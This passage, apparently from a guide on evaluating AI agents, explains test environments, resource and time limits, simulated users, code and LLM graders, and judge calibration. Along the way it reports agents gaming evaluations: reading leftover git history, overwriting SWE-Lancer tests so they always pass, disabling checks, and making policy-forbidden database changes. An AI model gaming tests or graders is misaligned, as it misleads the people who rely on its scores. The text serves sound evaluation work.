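The environment is everything the agent can read or change during a trial. The shop's environment is a copy of its customer database, the refund tool and the policy. Developers usually package an environment as a container, an isolated bundle of software that they can start afresh for each trial. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, notes that one task's container may hold a whole project with several running programs, and that grading may need its own container.

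Every trial should start from the same clean state. If the database still holds the $48 refund from the previous trial, the next agent will see that the customer has already been refunded, correctly decline to pay again, and fail. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history, a log of changes to the code, from previous trials. Leftovers also link trials that should be independent. If one full disk makes ten trials fail, those failures don't show how often the agent itself fails.

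Agents must also not have access to the answers. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a programming benchmark that left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent could read them. Answers can also reach the agent through the scaffold. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed one scaffold's results from its TAU-bench Airline leaderboard because the scaffold's built-in examples included tasks from the test. When the software company Cursor blocked access to the git history and restricted internet use, one model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

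Tasks can also break when someone changes a website, data service or software package they depend on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed containers, but agents could still reach the internet. Buchanan and colleagues attributed faults in 12 of the 28 broken tasks to changes of this kind, although Terminal-Bench (2026), the makers' release note for the repaired version 2.1, gives the number as nine. Developers can repair such tasks by removing the outside dependency or fixing it at a particular version. Rerunning the reference solution at intervals reveals many new breakages, because a solution that used to pass will fail.

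Dates need freezing too. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the test order is dated 1 March, the right answer changes from "refund" to "refuse" at the end of the month unless the harness also sets the agent's clock. A frozen environment gradually becomes less like the real one. When the shop changes its refund policy, it should issue a new, numbered version of the suite and test both the old and new agents on it, because scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

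Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks because the test environments are hard to run. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties.

### Memory limits

The memory and processing power available to a container affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for its task, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than at the strictest setting, which is more than the gap between many adjacent entries on public leaderboards.

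Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of trials, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agents began to solve problems they couldn't have solved before, because they could install large packages or run tests that need a lot of memory. In a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models start by installing a standard collection of data-science software, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under the same limit.

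Both limits are reasonable, but they test different things. A company may want to know how well an agent works with little memory or what it can do with plenty. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the container, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guarantee met that condition. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

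For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues instead raised resource limits that were too tight until the reference solution and the grader had at least one and a half times what they needed. This guarantees that the task is feasible, though an agent could still run out of resources if it takes a heavier but equally valid approach.

### How much of the scaffold effect is a time limit

Earlier comparisons found scaffold effects ranging from almost nothing to more than 70 points. Time limits explain part of the variation. According to PyTorchKR's account of the Hugging Face guide, changing only the scaffold can lower accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by as much as 29.9 points. That drop occurs when an OpenAI model runs under Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold, instead of OpenAI's own Codex.

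The guide took this figure from the Terminal-Bench audit, *Benchmarks as Software*. In an earlier version, Buchanan, Linderman and Re wrote that a larger budget for each task closes the gap, and concluded that the scaffold affected speed, not ability. The longer version of November 2026 qualifies this. With GPT 5.4, Codex led Terminus-2 by about 20 points at the standard time limit, and the lead disappeared when agents had up to 32 times as long. With the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the extra time cut the lead from 30 points to 5. Speed therefore explained most of the difference, but not all of it for the smaller model.

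At 32 times the standard limit, a task with a 15-minute limit would get eight hours. Buchanan and colleagues chose this as an upper bound to distinguish slow agents from stuck ones, and tested only some of the agents this way because of the cost. At the standard limit, more than half of all failed trials had run out of time. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI, though the models in the two groups also differed.

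Whether the time limit is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. A customer waiting for a refund cares about speed, so the shop should set the limit at roughly the time a customer will wait and count anything slower as a failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack given a whole weekend should hardly limit its time. If timeouts and wrong answers are both reported only as "failed", readers can't tell them apart, and evaluators can easily fix this by counting them separately.

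Scaffolds also seem to fail in characteristic ways. In Vats and Golev's comparison, agents under OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, those under OpenHands-SDK tended to run out of turns or fail at checking their work, and those under Goose made reasoning errors. The pattern was the same for both models tested. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a longer time limit would help some scaffolds much more than others.

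The repairs to Terminal-Bench changed agents' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores shifted by up to 12 points and some agents moved by as many as three places, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. The original version, with faults in nearly a third of its tasks, could still be used to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. It was much less reliable for comparing agents with similar scores or for estimating what percentage of the work an agent can do.

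### Simulated users

An agent that repairs software can work alone, but a customer support agent needs a customer to talk to. Hiring people to play customers in thousands of trials is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use a second language model, called a simulated user, instead.

The software company Sierra built τ-bench around this idea. Each task combines four things:

- a database of customers and bookings or orders, with tools that let the agent read and change it
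- a policy document, which sets out what the agent may and may not do
- instructions for the simulated user, which describe the customer's situation and goal
- an answer key for the grader

The agent never sees the simulated user's instructions, so it has to discover the customer's goal through conversation. In one airline example, the customer wants to change a flight booked on a basic economy fare, which the policy forbids. The agent has to look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse the change, and it can then suggest cancelling the booking and making a new one. The agent alters the database only after the customer tells it to just cancel. A customer with fixed lines couldn't take part in this exchange, because the customer's replies depend on what the agent offers.

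The shop could give its simulated user instructions like these: "You bought a lamp and a set of glasses, and the lamp arrived broken. You want your money back. You are annoyed and write in short sentences. Begin by saying that your order came broken, and name the lamp only if the agent asks." The facts and the goal determine the correct refund. The persona, here the annoyance and the short sentences, affects only the conversation, so the shop can rerun the task with the same facts and goal but a cheerful, confused or long-winded customer.

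τ²-bench, a later version that Sierra released in June 2025, lets the simulated customer act as well as talk. For example, a telecom customer may have to change a phone setting, and the agent has to explain how. τ³-bench, from March 2026, added spoken conversations and tasks that require searching a company's documents. It contains 375 tasks in four domains: airline, retail, telecom and banking (Sierra, *tau3-bench*, 2026).

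For τ³-bench, Sierra also repaired tasks in the older domains, using audits by Amazon and corrections from Anthropic and others. A score on "tau-bench" therefore means little without the version. An agent could do much better on the repaired airline tasks of 2026 than on those of 2024 without having improved, even though the two sets share a setting and a general design.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

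A simulated user is a language model, so it can make mistakes, and the grader counts them against the agent. If the simulated customer mistakenly says that the glasses broke, the agent refunds the glasses, and the trial counts as a failure because the answer key lists the lamp. The simulated user can also be too helpful. If its first message identifies the lamp as the broken item, the agent no longer has to notice that information is missing, and the trial no longer tests how the agent handles ambiguity.

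Together, these faults can narrow the gap between good and bad agents' scores. Suppose one agent always asks which item broke and succeeds in 90% of trials when the simulated customer behaves as instructed. Another guesses without asking and is right half the time. Suppose also that the simulated customer gives away the answer in 20% of trials, and in another 10% names the wrong item if asked. The first agent's score falls to 81%, because it acts on the wrong replies. The second agent's score rises to 60%, because it benefits from the giveaways and never hears the wrong replies. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 21.

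Other faults in simulated users are harder to spot in a transcript because nothing they say is false. A model playing a customer may be more patient than a real person, write more clearly, answer every question and never step away from the conversation. An agent that asks six questions when one would be enough would score too well with such a customer. Spoken conversations also pose difficulties that typed ones don't. In its voice tests, Sierra found that agents given requests with several steps did one part and forgot the rest.

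The model that plays the simulated user is therefore part of the test. Replacing it with a newer one can change the scores even if the agent, tasks and graders stay the same, so evaluators should report the model and its instructions along with the scaffold and time limit. They can estimate how often the simulated user makes mistakes by reading a sample of transcripts and comparing what it said with what its instructions allowed. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because an agent may have passed only because the simulated user revealed information it should have withheld.

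The shop can't learn from that check whether the simulated customer resembles a real one. To find out, it would need to have people play the same customers, with the same facts and goals, against the same agents. If the pass rates change but the agents' ranking doesn't, the simulated user is still good enough for choosing between agents, though not for predicting how many customers will get the right refund. If the ranking changes, it isn't good enough for either. The people should include some who resemble the shop's actual customers, since software engineers playing customers may write rather like the model.

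## How performance is graded

After a trial of the broken-order task, the harness has a transcript and a copy of the shop's database, which a grader uses to judge the agent's performance. The grader can be a program that looks up the refund, a language model that assesses whether the reply suited an annoyed customer, or an experienced support worker who reads the conversation. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, LLM judges where code won't work, and people sparingly, mostly to check the other graders.

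### Code checks

A code grader applies a fixed rule to something the harness recorded. It can compare text with an expected answer, run tests on a program the agent wrote, query a database, look for a particular tool call or count the turns in a conversation. In the broken-order task, one query can confirm that the database holds exactly one new refund, $48 for the lamp, and another rule can confirm that the identity check came before the refund. These checks cost little to run and normally give the same verdict every time, and a developer can usually see why one failed.

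A rule-based grader handles only the cases its author thought of. Suppose it searches the agent's closing message for "refunded your lamp". It would fail an agent that wrote "the $48 for the lamp is on its way back to you" and pass one that wrote "I have not refunded your lamp". Zhu and colleagues include both problems in their checklist, along with a third, which is that an agent may list every possible answer. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader looked for a piece of text from the database in the agent's reply, so an agent could pass by pasting in the whole database.

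Checks on the final state of the environment need similar care. If the shop's policy allows either a card refund or store credit, the grader has to accept both. It also has to check the records that should not have changed. Otherwise, an agent that should refund only the lamp could pass after refunding both orders.

In the cybersecurity benchmark CVE-Bench, the grader for one type of attack checked the database's log for the command SLEEP. A command can appear in the log without the database executing it, so agents could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

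### Outcome validity

A grader without outcome validity passes failed work or fails good work. The size of the resulting error varied greatly across the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed.

KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Its grader runs each kernel on random inputs and compares the results with those of a correct program, a method called fuzz testing. The inputs varied in their numbers but not in their shape or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that would break on other shapes could still pass. According to Zhu and colleagues, this raised the share of kernels counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. Poorly chosen numbers can also hide errors. For example, the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so if every test input is negative, a kernel that always returns zero looks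 correct.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, so it could replace each test with one that checked whether 1 equals 1. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity, because the benchmark didn't keep the agent away from the answers, but the effect is that the grader passes work the agent never did. NIST calls exploiting flaws in automated scoring "grader gaming" and has found models disabling checks on coding benchmarks.

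The errors in WebArena, where agents use websites, were smaller. Its text search passed any reply that contained the expected answer, no matter how much irrelevant material surrounded it. For tasks with no answer, the LLM judge accepted an empty reply. These faults inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

Graders can also be too strict. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks, often because the grader looked for parts of a page that no longer existed. This lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.

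A small grading error can reorder a leaderboard because neighbouring scores are often close. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on SWE-bench Verified, where incorrect repairs passed the tests on 5.2% of tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, had several of these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly. After the team fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic reports only the combined gain, so the 53 points can't all be attributed to grading errors. The rounding problem is easy to fix, since a grader that accepted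 any answer within 0.01 of the expected one would have passed 96.12.

### Testing a grader with a deliberate cheat

A reference solution tests whether a grader accepts good work. Evaluators can also submit a deliberately bad attempt to test whether it rejects bad work. The Hugging Face guide did this for its graphene task, in which a physics laboratory wants an agent to analyse Raman spectra (measurements of how a material scatters light) and calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material. The bad attempt was a script that read peaks from the spectra. PyTorchKR notes that a grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks on all eight tasks, although the script never fitted a curve.

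A laboratory that needs only the ratio, and whose spectra are as clean as these synthetic ones, might reasonably prefer the script, which is simpler and cheaper. The script counts as a cheat because the task was meant to measure whether an agent can fit spectra. Correct ratios on eight clean examples are poor evidence that the agent can do the work if the laboratory's data are noisy or it also needs the peak widths.

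The shop could write several bad attempts at the broken-order task, each aimed at a different grader:

- One refunds both orders, which passes a check that only looks for the lamp refund.
- Another refunds the lamp without checking the customer's identity, which passes every check on refunds in the final database.
- A third refunds nothing and writes "I've refunded your lamp", which may pass a judge that reads only the messages.
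- The last asks which order broke and then stops, which passes a rubric that covers only clarifying questions.

The full set of graders should reject all four. These scripts take little time to write, and the shop can rerun them whenever someone changes a grader.

A grader should also record why an attempt failed. In the guide's trials, the model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times, but only two of those failures were bad fits. In the other 11, the agent produced no results file. Reading the transcripts revealed this difference, which the score alone didn't show.

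### LLM judges and rubrics

Evaluators usually give an LLM judge the transcript and a rubric, and sometimes a policy or a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict, often with a reason. Evaluators may also have it pick the better of two transcripts, or have several judges vote. Unlike a text search, an LLM judge can recognise that two differently worded replies both explain a refund clearly. But it costs more to run than code and may give different verdicts on the same transcript.

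Vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts, so each criterion should be a question that two readers could answer the same way from the transcript, such as "Did the agent say which item it had refunded?" A rubric for the broken-order task might contain five such yes-or-no questions, each with a note on borderline cases.

Anthropic suggests giving each quality its own judge, which sees only the criteria for that quality. A judge that marks everything at once may give a higher mark for accuracy because the tone is pleasant, much as shared scoring methods made unrelated benchmarks agree in the study by Desai and colleagues. Separate judges reduce the chance that one verdict influences another, but they may share the same biases if they all run on the same model. The shop would also pay for five calls per conversation instead of one.

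Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, because otherwise it may make up a reason for a verdict. Evaluators then need a rule for scoring unknowns, because if a judge answers "Unknown" on 20% of trials, counting them as passes gives a score 20 points higher than counting them as failures. The shop could send these trials to a person and report how many there were.

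Judges also have systematic biases. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) lists three that earlier researchers documented. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, one with verbosity bias favours longer answers, and a judge model with self-preference favours its own output. Running each comparison a second time with the answers in reverse order exposes position bias. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce self-preference. Verbosity bias is harder to correct because a longer reply to a customer is sometimes better.

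The tone of a judge's instructions can affect its ratings. Im describes a study by Chou in which the attitude expressed in the prompt had a large effect on how judges rated code quality. The judges agreed with one another only moderately.

### Combining the verdicts

After grading each criterion, evaluators can require the agent to pass all of them, or they can add up weighted marks and set a passing threshold. The choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose an agent meets each of five criteria in 90% of trials, independently of the others. Its average mark is 90%, but it meets all five in only about 59% of trials (0.9^5).

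When marks are weighted, an agent can pass despite a serious failure. Suppose a shop grades its customer service agent by giving 50 points for the right refund, 20 for checking identity, 20 for asking which order was broken and 10 for tone, and sets the pass mark at 80. An agent that never checks identity but earns full points on everything else gets 80 and passes.

Requiring every criterion to pass has a different problem, because the graders' own mistakes accumulate. If each of five graders wrongly fails 2% of good trials, independently of the others, a flawless agent scores about 90%. Each added criterion lowers the score a little further, even if the agent always meets it.

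Anthropic also mentions hybrid scoring, which could keep the refund and the identity check as conditions of passing. It argues for partial credit on tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails at the start. Partial credit helps a developer see which step to fix, though the customer gets no refund in either case.

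### Human raters

Human raters can read the same material as an LLM judge and draw on experience of real customers. But they're slow and expensive, and they get tired. People with the right expertise may also be hard to find, because far fewer people can judge whether tax advice is correct than whether a reply is rude.

Evaluators often use human verdicts as the standard for other graders, but people also disagree with each other. In Im's study, two annotators labelled 120 conversations between agents and simulated customers. The annotators saw the company's policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript and the changes to the database, but not the automatic graders' verdicts. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of the conversations, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%.

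The annotators then met and agreed on a narrower definition, under which a conversation was compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. When they judged the policy question again separately, agreement rose to 74%. In total, the annotators disagreed at least once on 62 of the 120 conversations. They resolved these disagreements in another meeting and wrote down a reason for each decision. If a team reports only the final labels, readers can't see how much discussion went into them.

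### Calibrating a judge against people

Evaluators calibrate an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on the same transcripts and revising the rubric or prompt where the two differ. They need to choose the measure of agreement carefully, because a high percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading when most trials are good.

In this invented example, support staff and an LLM judge both grade 100 transcripts:

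| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fail it | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Staff pass it | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 2 + 87 = 89 transcripts, or 89%. A program that passed every transcript without reading it would agree on 90%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for agreement by chance. If the judge failed 5% of transcripts at random, both sides would fail a transcript 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. That makes 86% agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

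κ = (0.89 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.21

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A widely used scale labels anything above 0.21 as at least "fair", so this judge's score of 0.214 counts as fair even though the judge misses eight of the ten bad transcripts. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that the scale comes from behavioural research with human raters and has no special authority for AI. Caban adds that Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed raters who both score every item. A changing panel of judges needs a different statistic, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

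Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

The shop can learn more from two simpler figures, the catch rate and the false alarm rate. This judge catches 2 of 10 bad transcripts (20%) and wrongly fails 3 of 90 good ones (3.3%). With both figures, the shop can estimate the true failure rate on new conversations from the judge's verdicts:

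true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge fails 5% of next month's conversations, the estimate is 10%, but if it fails 7%, the estimate is 22%. Because a two-point change in the share of failed conversations moves the estimate by 12 points, this judge is nearly useless for tracking quality from month to month.

The catch rate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten bad transcripts. A 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 10 runs from about 3% to 56%. The shop should collect more failures for its calibration set, even if the set then has a higher share of failures than normal traffic. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, the same judge would agree with the staff only about 58% of the time. Its catch rate and false alarm rate would stay the same, which is a good reason to report those two rates.

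### Four graders on the same 2,160 trials

Im found a judge with much the same fault on τ²-bench. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, three times under each of four safeguard settings. That made 2,160 trials, all of which Im graded in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
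- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript and the tool calls, but had neither the answer key nor the policy.
- The same judge graded again with the policy in its prompt.
- A simple code check compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one took place.

In one trial, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy didn't allow it. The benchmark's scoring and the code check both marked the trial as a failure, but the judge passed it after reading a conversation that ended politely.

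The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of trials, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the benchmark scored as failures. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.07 between the two, calculated from Im's counts. The judge's consistency is less impressive given that it passed about 95% of all trials, since a judge that passed trials at random at that rate would give the same verdict twice about 90% of the time.

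Im compared the graders with human annotators, who had labelled whether the agent handled the request correctly in 120 trials, weighted to represent all 2,160. The benchmark's scoring agreed with their labels 82% of the time, the code check 77%, and the judge 58% without the policy and 62% with it. A grader that passed every trial would have agreed 57% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's mistakes were passing bad trials (39.9% of all trials) rather than failing good ones (1.8%). The benchmark's scoring failed good trials (11.2%) more often than it passed bad ones (7.0%).

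The 120 trials included 11 in which the agent made a change to the database that it should have withheld. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. It had seen shortened versions of long transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
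|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple code check | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, the strongest judge was clearly better than the others. When given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 trials that the annotators considered fully correct. Testing it only on bad trials would not have revealed this problem.

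The code check's perfect result on the 11 cases follows from Im's definition of them. A trial counted as a forbidden change only if the annotators thought the decision wrong and the task called for no change, and the code check automatically fails every such trial. A fairer comparison uses all 53 trials in which the annotators thought the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the code check caught 24. In most of the trials the code check missed, the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

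Eleven cases are also too few for exact rates. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 out of 11 would run from about 23% to 83%, but repeated trials of the same task are not fully independent. All the judges came from one company, and the two annotators were Im and a colleague. The finding that the smaller judges pass too much is better supported, because it also appears in the full set of 2,160 trials.

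An LLM judge can make mistakes when its input is incomplete, as happened with Im's safeguards. Before the agent changed any data, another model checked the request against the policy. The safeguards didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, which agents made in 11.1% of trials without them. In two retail trials that Im traced, the checking model rejected legitimate requests because it lacked information. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one trial the order's status appeared at character 950. In the other, the customer's identity check was missing from the summary. Evaluators who shorten transcripts for a judge can cause the same kind of error, so they should read what the judge receives.

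### Grading the outcome or the path

Evaluators disagree about how much graders should consider the steps an agent took. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. For example, one support agent might look up the customer's orders before checking their identity, while another checks identity first. If both refund the lamp correctly, a grader that requires one sequence will fail a good agent. Anthropic's engineers therefore usually prefer to grade what the agent produced.

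A guide from the chip maker NVIDIA gives more weight to the path the agent takes. Evaluators specify which tools the agent may use, the maximum number of calls and the expected format of each call, then measure how well the agent complies. This helps control cost. But a limit on calls may penalise an agent that makes an extra call to check its work, so the shop would do better to report the number of calls than to fail trials for exceeding a limit.

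Policy compliance is a stronger reason to look at the path. If an agent refunds $48 for the lamp without checking the customer's identity, the database records the same refund as if it had checked, so a grader that looks only at the refund will miss the violation. The next request may come from a thief. Im, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench and found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data were hidden policy violations, even when the final database matched the answer key.

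The two positions overlap. Anthropic objects to scripts that dictate every step, but its example of a refund task requires the agent to call the identity-checking tool. A reasonable rule is to grade a step if someone would object to its absence even when the outcome was right. The shop would object to a missing identity check, but not to an unusual order of lookups. This rule doesn't settle every case. If an agent refunds the glasses, notices the mistake, reverses it and refunds the lamp, Im's annotators would have counted the trial as compliant, but a bank might not.

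Compliance is hard to grade. In Im's main comparison, none of the four graders did better at judging it than a rule that marked every trial compliant, which agreed with the human labels 69% of the time. Im also cites a study by Mohammadi in which LLM judges found only 45% of the mistakes made along the way when the final answer was correct.

Im proposes turning each clause of a policy into a separate check on the recorded events, though nobody has yet tested this on the same trials. The check for "verify the customer's identity before any refund" takes a few lines of code. A clause such as "offer a refund only when a replacement would not help" is harder to check, because two experienced support workers could read the same conversation and disagree. The shop would have to decide what the clause means before any grader could apply it.

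## Measuring whether the agent understood the request

Graders have to infer the agent's understanding from what it asked, said and did, because neither the transcript nor the database records it. They need this inference to judge two of the shop's five qualities, understanding and the handling of ambiguity.

### Signs of understanding

Suppose a customer writes, "The lamp I ordered last week arrived broken. Please refund my card, I don't want store credit." If the agent starts a refund rather than a replacement, it has identified the goal. If it selects the lamp order and finds the $48 price, it has extracted the details, and if it refunds the card, it has respected the constraint. All of these choices appear in one tool call, which names the refund tool and passes it the lamp's order number, the amount and the payment method. Code can check this call, so it is the most convenient evidence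 that the agent understood the request.

Researchers measured something similar in dialogue systems long before language models could use tools. These systems worked from a fixed list of intents, such as booking a table, and each intent had slots to fill, such as the time and the number of guests. *Intent accuracy* is the share of messages for which the system picked the right intent. *Joint goal accuracy* is the share of turns in which every slot had the right value, so one wrong slot makes the whole turn count as wrong. A system that gets each of five slots right 95% of the time, independently, has a joint goal accuracy of 77% (0.95^5).

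Those systems had to output their reading of the request in a format their designers had chosen. Agents don't work from a list of intents, but a grader can compare the names and arguments of their tool calls with the expected ones in much the same way. But the comparison can't show why an argument is wrong. An agent that refunds $84 for the lamp has probably miscopied the price, while one that refunds $35 for the glasses has picked the wrong order.

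Constraints need a separate score because an agent can finish the work and still ignore them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models under each of four scaffolds on 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions. With complete requests, the agents finished the work in 77.0% of runs and nearly always kept to the constraints. When the constraints were ambiguous, the agents still finished in 72.3% of runs but both finished and complied in only 33.7%.

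A correct outcome can also come from a guess. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to identify an item on a website from a request and a series of images from the user's point of view. On 28 tasks that called for clarification, four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. Reviewers found that in 69 of those successes, what the agent knew when it chose still left at least two items that the request could have meant. The agent had received an answer that settled which item was meant in only three of the successes.

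The shop can expose guessing by varying the hidden facts. If the lamp is broken in half of the tasks and the glasses in the other half, an agent that always refunds the first order will fail half the tasks. A grader can also require the agent to ask which item is broken before it issues the refund, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as handling the ambiguity well.

### Misunderstanding or failed execution

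Suppose the agent refunds the wrong item in 6 of 10 trials. To find out why, evaluators can repeat the test with the same model, scaffold and database, but state the request in full: "The lamp from my order of 3 March arrived broken. Please refund the $48 to my card." If the agent now passes all ten trials, it can carry out the refund but had trouble working out what the customer wanted. If it still fails six, the problem is in how it carries out the refund. The restated request should add facts but no instructions on procedure, because a reminder to check the customer's identity, for example, would also make the refund easier to carry out.

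In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including code, database queries and tool calls. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs, given that Jay makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. All 15 models did worse with the split instructions, by 39% on average.

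Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which might lose some information. To check whether this caused the drop in performance, the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. The models then did 95.1% as well as on the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the drop. When the pieces arrived one at a time, the models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, give a complete answer too early and then rely on it.

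Where the request is restated affects the score. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 with the pieces spread over several turns. Listing the pieces in a fresh conversation raised the score to 90.9, but restating them all in a last message in the same conversation raised it only to 76.6, about half of the way back. An evaluator who restates the request at the end of a failed conversation will therefore blame execution for some failures caused by the earlier turns.

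Newer models have the same weakness, though perhaps less of it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. The losses were largest on tool calls and database queries.

The researchers then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores on tool calls rose by 22.3 points, which suggests that the models' earlier answers had caused errors. On coding tasks, however, scores fell by 13.3 points, presumably because the earlier drafts contained useful work. Across all tasks the gain was only 2.7 points, so replacing the replies is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

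The comparison can also start from a complete task and make the request more lifelike. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user phrase 74 computer tasks as different people might, such as domain experts, retired people and students. The agent saw only the conversation. Average completion across nine models fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 0.678 to about 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra from 0.675 to about 0.43. Experts' requests were the easiest for every model, but even these lowered completion by 0.185 on average.

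For each requirement of a task, the researchers recorded whether the user had raised it, whether the agent had acted on it and whether the result met it. They could then tell whether a requirement was missed because the user never raised it, because the agent didn't act on it, or because the agent acted on it and got it wrong. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on a requirement the user raised but failed to meet it. The agent may have misunderstood the request in these cases, or understood it and done the work badly, so a control using the original instructions is still needed to tell the two apart.

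### Deliberate gaps and faulty tasks

A vague request is a fair test if the evaluators know what is missing, the agent can find it out, and the grader rewards the agent for doing so. The broken-order task meets these conditions because the simulated customer will name the lamp when the agent asks. If the grader instead required store credit, but neither the policy nor the customer's instructions mentioned it, the agent could not learn this by asking and would fail because of a flaw in the test.

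*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes software and database tasks and removes or obscures three to five facts in each. Two checks distinguish these deliberate gaps from faults in the task. When a set of reference models cannot ask questions, they must pass the task no more than 5% of the time, which rules out tasks where agents can guess or look up the missing facts. When all the facts are restored, at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time, which shows that the rest of the task works.

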